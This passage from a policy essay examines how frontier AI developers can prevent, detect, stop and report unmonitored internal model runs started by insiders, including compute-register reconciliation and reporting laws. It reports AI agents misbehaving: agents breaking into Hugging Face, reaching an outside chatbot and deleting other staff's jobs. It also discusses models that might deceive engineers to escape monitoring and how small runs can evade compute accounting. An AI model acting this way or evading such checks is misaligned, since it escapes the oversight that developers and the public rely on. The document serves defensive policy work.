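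Continuing to review existing staff looks more promising, because there are often warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97% of the cases, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the attack, and 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. These figures suggest that a company should reconsider people's access when it dismisses or demotes them, and that handling complaints fairly is a cheap security measure. They don't show that worrying behaviour predicts sabotage, because the study did not count the many unhappy employees who did no harm.

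A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors, yet every formal evaluation of him was positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of people with his training, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. A developer with only a few engineers who can manage its largest training runs would face similar pressure to overlook odd behaviour by one of them.

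The anthrax letters of 2001 show another gap in vetting. Bunn and Sagan, who accept the FBI's case that Bruce Ivins sent them, think he wanted to revive interest in his field and probably did not intend to kill anybody. If so, a search for terrorist sympathies would have found none. An AI researcher might similarly decide that only a frightening demonstration will make the world take the technology seriously. Such a person could pass every loyalty check because he does wish his country and employer well.

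The people who run the checks need to be checked most closely. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided postings that would have required a lie detector test. In one database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The nearest equivalents at an AI developer are the engineers who maintain the monitoring and decide who gets access.

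### What developers have committed to

Public commitments on insiders cover less than RAND's list and can exclude the most dangerous people. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", the set of protections it applies to its more dangerous models. The company explained that stopping such people would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

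Delaney and colleagues give insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example of sophisticated insiders, but the term may cover many more people. When Anthropic introduced the exclusion for sophisticated insiders in May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt objected that the standard no longer had to withstand an employee with access to systems that process the weights. On that reading, the standard leaves out the people who could most easily start an unmonitored run. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating the limit openly, and a claim to stop every spy would be less believable.

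OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says safeguards need to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". This wording is broader than Anthropic's and makes no exception for sophisticated insiders, but it is a general aim, which is much harder for an outsider to check than RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for those that could greatly speed up AI research. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so the framework could recommend extra security for a dangerous model without recommending much protection against staff.

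None of these provisions explicitly includes or exempts senior staff. But a standard that doesn't cover people with legitimate access to the weights may not cover executives who can grant themselves that access.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. It requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by models themselves. Developers that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

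A commitment also has to work in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Companies may have little time to improve these controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) called for companies to have security that stops both AI systems and human insiders from stealing critical software before AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. It warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper was published in April 2025 would not finish before the spring of 2027. The paper also projected that agents might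 complete software tasks that take an expert a full week by early 2027. METR found that agents could already do so on some projects in mid-2026.

### Security against speed

All of these controls take time from people who are competing to build better models, and those who lose enough time look for ways around the rules. The Reuters report gives some evidence of this tension at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff had taken these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

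These sources may remember the arguments they lost better than those they won, and most of them were worried about theft by outsiders, not about unmonitored runs. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. According to one source, the executive in charge of the programme reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so it is hard to tell whether the company acted because of the earlier warnings or because of the embarrassment.

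Approvals can take less time than complaints about them imply. If 500 people each make two requests a week and wait half an hour for each answer, they lose 500 hours a week, or 2.5% of their combined working time. Most would do something else while they waited, so the loss would be lower. But some waits are much longer than average, and people remember those, such as when a request made on a Friday evening isn't answered until Monday. Waiting also delays more work when each person supervises many agents, because all of them may stop at once.

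Some security rules add work without protecting anything. Roger Johnston, a security specialist quoted by Bunn and Sagan, estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, absurd, ineffective or harmful. This is an expert's guess, not a measurement, but it fits how companies add a rule after each incident and seldom remove one. Bunn and Sagan recommend regularly finding and abolishing such rules, partly because employees who meet one senseless rule start to doubt the others.

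A developer can use the time it saves to make the approved route the fastest one. Software could immediately approve routine runs that keep every safeguard and send the few that remove one to an on-duty human approver, who would answer within minutes. An engineer who can start a monitored run in ten seconds has little reason to write her own program, and a researcher whose proposal gets an answer the same day has less reason to go ahead without approval. A fast official system also makes it harder for a model to convince anyone that the system doesn't work.

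A fast approval route would not deter a spy, who would also welcome a quick approval. The route must therefore be limited to safe requests, but a company under pressure may be tempted to speed up risky ones as well. The company would also have to pay engineers to maintain the route while its competitors' engineers worked on new models. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage, but the EU's code applies only to those that choose to sign it.

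## Finding, stopping and reporting an unmonitored run

Controls on launches will sometimes fail, and a monitor can't flag a run that never passes through it. The developer has to find such a run through the chips it occupies, the weights it loads or the people who know about it.

### Comparing approved runs with the chips in use

A register of approved deployments lists every use of a model that the company has agreed to. An entry might give the model, the person responsible, the purpose, the safeguards, the computing budget and an end date. In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, in which companies would describe a system in writing before using it internally and a dedicated board would supervise decisions about internal use.

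A register contains only what people chose to put in it. To find the rest, the company needs a separate record of what its chips did. Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that can detect serious misuse of computing power, such as an unauthorised training run. They were thinking mainly of AI agents, but a job uses the same computing power when a person starts it.

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, which can supply 24,000 GPU-hours a day. One evening the developer compares the register with the cluster's own measurements.

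| Use | Approved GPU-hours | Measured GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for staff | 10,000 | 9,410 |
| Training the next model | 12,000 | 11,950 |
| Safety tests | 1,300 | 1,190 |
| No entry in the register | 0 | 240 |
| Idle | – | 1,210 |

Suppose somebody uses ten GPUs all day without an entry in the register. That is only 1% of a 1,000-GPU cluster, but it stands out because the register shows no approved use for those GPUs. The explanation will usually be innocent, such as a project that somebody forgot to register. If these false alarms happen every day, staff will stop investigating them, so the register has to be easy to update.

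A small run inside an approved budget is much harder to find. Suppose a member of the safety-testing team uses ten GPUs for an hour on a run that nobody approved. The team's total rises from 1,190 to 1,200 GPU-hours, which is still within budget. If the total normally varies by about 50 from day to day, nobody could pick out the extra ten.

Repeating the run every day would make it somewhat easier to find. The ordinary variation of 50 GPU-hours a day shrinks to about 3 when averaged over 250 working days (50 ÷ √250), so an extra 10 GPU-hours a day might show up in the yearly figures. But this works only if the team's workload otherwise stays the same, which is unlikely at a fast-growing company. Tighter budgets would also help, though honest researchers would then run out more often and need a quick way to ask for more.

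Computing accounts are therefore best for finding large or long runs. If the company compares the figures only in the evening, it can't use them to stop a one-hour run, but they may still help investigators afterwards. Different teams should control the register and the measurements, so that no single person can change both.

### Records of access and colleagues who speak up

Records of who opened the weights can reveal a run too small to notice in the computing accounts. Anyone who runs a model outside the official service has to load the weights from somewhere, whether the run lasts an hour or a month. If 100 people each open the weights twice a day, the company gets 200 records a day. If software can match 99% of these to registered work, someone has to ask about only two. Giving fewer people access makes checking easier because there are fewer records.

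These records reveal less about people who open the weights every day for work. They also don't help if somebody uses special access to a copy that is already running, because that person doesn't have to open the weights file. A register listing the safeguards for each use could help there, since an entry without a working log would prompt questions. Anthropic discovered its unlogged agents only after one deleted other people's jobs.

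Colleagues may notice things that aren't in any record, such as a result that nobody can explain or a project that an executive has made secret. They need to be able to tell someone who doesn't report to the person they suspect. They should also be able to ask about an unusual job without accusing anyone, because most unusual jobs have an innocent explanation.

People who launched an unmonitored run by mistake are the best source of information, provided they don't expect to lose their jobs for admitting it. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a long-standing NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. An AI developer could make a similar promise to staff who report honest mistakes and still dismiss those who conceal a run.

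A company can test whether its measures against unmonitored runs work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It cites American airport security, which already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A company could similarly start a harmless run that is missing from the register and time how long it takes for somebody to ask about it. The measured time would probably be too short, because people are more alert when they suspect a test.

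### What developers disclose about monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily published figures on how they monitor internal use, each choosing its own measure. At each company, an automated system scans the agents' work and passes a small part of it to people. The table shows the shares that Pistillo and colleagues derive from the companies' publications.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
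| Date of the figures | March 2026 | August and September 2026 |
| What they count | Agents' coding sessions that the system passed on for review | Transcripts that staff reviewed |
| Out of what total | Internal coding sessions by agents | Transcripts on the most-used internal platform |
| Resulting share | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

Anthropic reported that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. It did not publish the total, but these figures imply 50 to 100 million a week, so any share of it is an estimate. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and staff then review about 50 a week.

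OpenAI's figure is between 10 and 200 times Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean people at OpenAI check that much larger a share of the work, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's covers only coding and counts sessions that its system passed on, while Anthropic's counts transcripts at a later stage, after more filtering. Transcripts also vary in how much work they cover. If one company records a day's work as a single transcript and another splits it into ten, the second will appear to review a tenth as much even if its staff read the same material.

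Neither share measures how much of all internal use the monitors cover. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, and Anthropic's figures apply to one platform. A low share of human review isn't necessarily bad, since most of what agents do is routine and reviewers might find nothing by reading more of it.

The figures are also of little use for finding rogue deployments, because an unmonitored run adds nothing to the number of flags or to the total. A company with 1,000 such runs could publish the same percentage as a company with none.

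A measure based on chips would be more informative. In the invented example, suppose the company monitors the staff assistant and the safety tests, and the unregistered job was also running a model. Monitoring then covers 10,600 of the 10,840 GPU-hours spent running models outside training, or about 98%. The unmonitored 2% shows up because the total comes from the chips, not the monitor.

Companies might be able to produce such a number with little extra work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) already ask for a related number, the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. They suggest measuring it in GPU-hours or tokens, averaged over a month.

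### Stopping the run

A dangerous run can continue for hours after a monitor flags it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026. The company's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began. An agent that takes 120 actions an hour could take 300 in those two and a half hours.

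Because this run was monitored, the alarm came quickly and there was a record to read. Staff who discover an unregistered job in the computing accounts may at first know only which account started it and which machines it is using.

The company has to revoke the account's access, or the person or the model could start another job with the same permissions. It also has to stop the current job, which may otherwise carry on with what it has already loaded. If an engineer's account is involved, the company should also suspend her other permissions until it knows whether she, the model or an intruder was using them. This can be unpleasant for an innocent employee, so it helps if everyone knows in advance that the suspension is routine.

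Stopping the job can destroy evidence, because an unmonitored run may have kept its reasoning and commands only in the machine's memory. If the danger isn't immediate, staff can disconnect the machines from the network and save their contents before switching them off. If the run is in the middle of an attack, they should stop it even if that destroys evidence. The company needs the evidence to find out whether it is dealing with a careless employee, a malicious one or a scheming model, because each calls for a different remedy.

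Then the company has to look for copies that the person may not know about, as with the engineer's weekend run. Investigators would need to check what else her account had started, which other accounts the run could have used, and what it had changed. If the run could write to training data or the company's code, they may have to restore versions from before it started.

Records of outgoing data can help investigators work out whether the model's weights were sent out over the network. If the weights take up one terabyte and only ten gigabytes left the data centre during the run, the complete file can't have left that way in that period. But somebody may have copied it earlier or carried it out on a disk, so the records don't prove that no copy exists outside the data centre.

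A serious incident could also raise more flags than staff can review. If it raised 5,000 and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years. They would work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the companies knows how much faster.

#### Inside the data centre and outside it

In its own data centre, the developer can usually stop only the unmonitored run, and it can shut down the whole building as a last resort. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a day costs $4.8 million, not counting delays to products and research. An engineer on night duty may hesitate to spend that much on a suspicion, so the company has to decide beforehand who may order a shutdown. It should include someone who can do so when the suspect is an executive.

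OpenAI's experience suggests that slow containment can be expensive too. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face had slowed OpenAI's model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The developer cannot itself shut down a model running on outside hardware. If a thief rents chips from a cloud company, that company can close the account once somebody identifies it. If the copy runs on a machine in someone's basement, the police have to find it. If a foreign government has the weights, it may refuse to stop, and it can make more copies than anyone could track down. The developer can then do little except warn likely victims, help them repair the flaws that the model might exploit, and tell its own government what the model can do.

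Governments would need a plan as well. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers and governments prepare emergency procedures together. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet members emergency powers over AI. These powers could help against an American company that refused to shut down a dangerous run, but they would be much less useful against a copy of the model abroad.

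### What the law requires developers to report

An employee's unmonitored run usually doesn't have to be reported if nobody gets hurt. The table applies four sets of rules to three cases in which an employee started the run.

| | Nobody is hurt | The employee steals the weights, but nobody is hurt | Somebody dies | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Usually not reportable | Apparently not reportable | Depends on how it happened | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
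| New York's RAISE Act | Usually not reportable | Apparently not reportable | Depends on how it happened | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois' SB 315 (audit rule) | An auditor might find it | An auditor might find it | An auditor might find it | Yearly audit |
| EU code of practice | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable if the breach is serious | Probably reportable | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

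#### California

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

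An engineer who skips monitoring to save time fits none of these descriptions. Even an employee who copies the weights to a private computer would apparently create no duty to report until somebody is hurt. If an employee used the model to help kill one person, the duty to report might depend on whether his access was "unauthorised", because he may have had permission to open the weights, though not for that purpose. It would be hard to call this a loss of control, since the model did what he asked. A single death is also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

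The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. The rule concerns deception by the model, so it doesn't cover an employee who lies to the company, but it could apply if a model tricks an engineer into running it without monitoring. The company may therefore have to report such a launch sooner than one by a malicious employee, as long as it realises what happened.

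The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This leaves a gap, because a company that never assesses launches by its own staff has nothing to summarise about them. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. The public gets only an annual report with anonymous, combined information.

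The law protects some of the employees who might reveal an unreported run. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, describes "enhanced whistleblower protections" for employees who report AI safety violations. These mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who looks after the cluster might not qualify, although she may be the first to notice an unexplained job. Other employment law may still protect her.

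#### New York

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is very similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. They may therefore start late if a company doesn't investigate an odd entry in its accounts.

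The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That includes insiders, but running a model on the company's own chips neither modifies nor transfers the weights, so the requirement covers theft better than it covers an unmonitored run.

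A large developer must also follow its own published framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework promises to monitor all internal use might break the law through a single unmonitored run, yet have no duty to report it to the state.

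Anyone, including an employee, may report a critical safety incident to the state. The state office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. The Act has no section on whistleblowers, though it leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

#### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains. The law also requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The audit rule doesn't require a company to report a particular run. An auditor might discover an unmonitored run by comparing the register with the computing accounts, but wouldn't find it by reading only the company's policies. Because the audits are annual, almost a year could pass before anybody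 looked at a run from January.

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to protect against insider threats, and it also has rules on reporting. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop or oversee other models. They must also describe all their security measures. A company can describe only the uses it knows about, so a hidden run would also be missing from this account.

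Under the code, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, which can include the theft of weights before anybody has used them to cause harm. This is an advantage over the American laws, since a warning would be most useful just after a theft. A careless run that stays inside the data centre and harms nobody would probably still go unreported.

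If companies had to report every unmonitored run, regulators would receive many accounts of forgotten paperwork, and employees might become less willing to admit mistakes. A sensible compromise would be for companies to report serious cases at once and give regulators a regular count of the rest, with the GPU-hours involved and how long each run lasted before somebody found it. A company that reported no unmonitored runs year after year would then have to explain how it had searched for them.

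### Reports to regulators and the public

A 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues would go beyond the legal minimum. A developer would have to write a risk report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue why this use is safe. The section on insiders would cover how the company vets staff, what security violations it has recorded, and how it controls and logs access. A regulator could use the record of violations to see whether unmonitored runs were becoming more common.

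They recommend giving this part to regulators in a confidential annex, because malicious employees could use it as a guide if it were public. This seems right for security details, but the public would then have to trust a few officials to read the annex and act on it. The company could still publish the number of unmonitored runs, since that would give an attacker little help.

Charnock and colleagues list questions that a developer should answer about its internal models, including roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, which uses the company prohibits, how it logs the models' activity, and how staff can report incidents. Developers would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. People could then check a company's later behaviour against its answers. If a company says that 200 people have access and an investigation finds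 900, investigators can point to the discrepancy without having to settle whether the company's safeguards were adequate in theory.

Both proposals depend on the developer's knowledge and honesty. A developer can't report a run it doesn't know about, and it may not want to report one that its executives started.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check some of this for themselves. They are independent experts who work in a developer's offices and have employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Other industries, such as nuclear power, banking and meat production, have long had on-site inspectors.

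In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators continuously, whatever its competitors do. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

The first two assessments were small. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks, and the investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face lasted six days. The team at OpenAI could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and it had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither assessment was meant to look for employees who had launched a model. Finding such employees would require the kind of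 infrastructure data that the team at OpenAI could not look at directly.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic had similar problems. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through. It would not have tested whether every run appears in a register, but if outsiders can't verify how a company divides its computing power between large categories, they are unlikely to find ten GPUs that belong to none of them.

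*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and concentrate on three areas: the monitoring of agents, the agents' permissions, and whether models are aligned. These areas mainly concern what models do, and the paper mentions protecting weights only as a possible later extension. An evaluator could follow this plan well and never check whether an engineer can start a model outside the official system. Evaluators could also examine the register, the computing accounts and the access records with little extra effort.

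Evaluators may be most useful because of the people they meet. An employee may tell an evaluator over lunch about a concern that she would not put in writing or raise with her manager. If an executive is running a secret project, such a conversation could be more useful than any record, since the executive may control the records.

Embedded evaluators are also insiders, and one of them could steal information or work for a foreign government. The developer can limit this risk by vetting them, giving them company devices and restricting what they take out of the building, but each restriction also gives the company more control over what they see. The paper recommends giving evaluators anything they ask for unless the developer can state a specific reason to refuse, and taking serious concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.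 It also mentions that developers might be reassured by contracts that let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings, but a chief executive could use such a clause to help hide misconduct.
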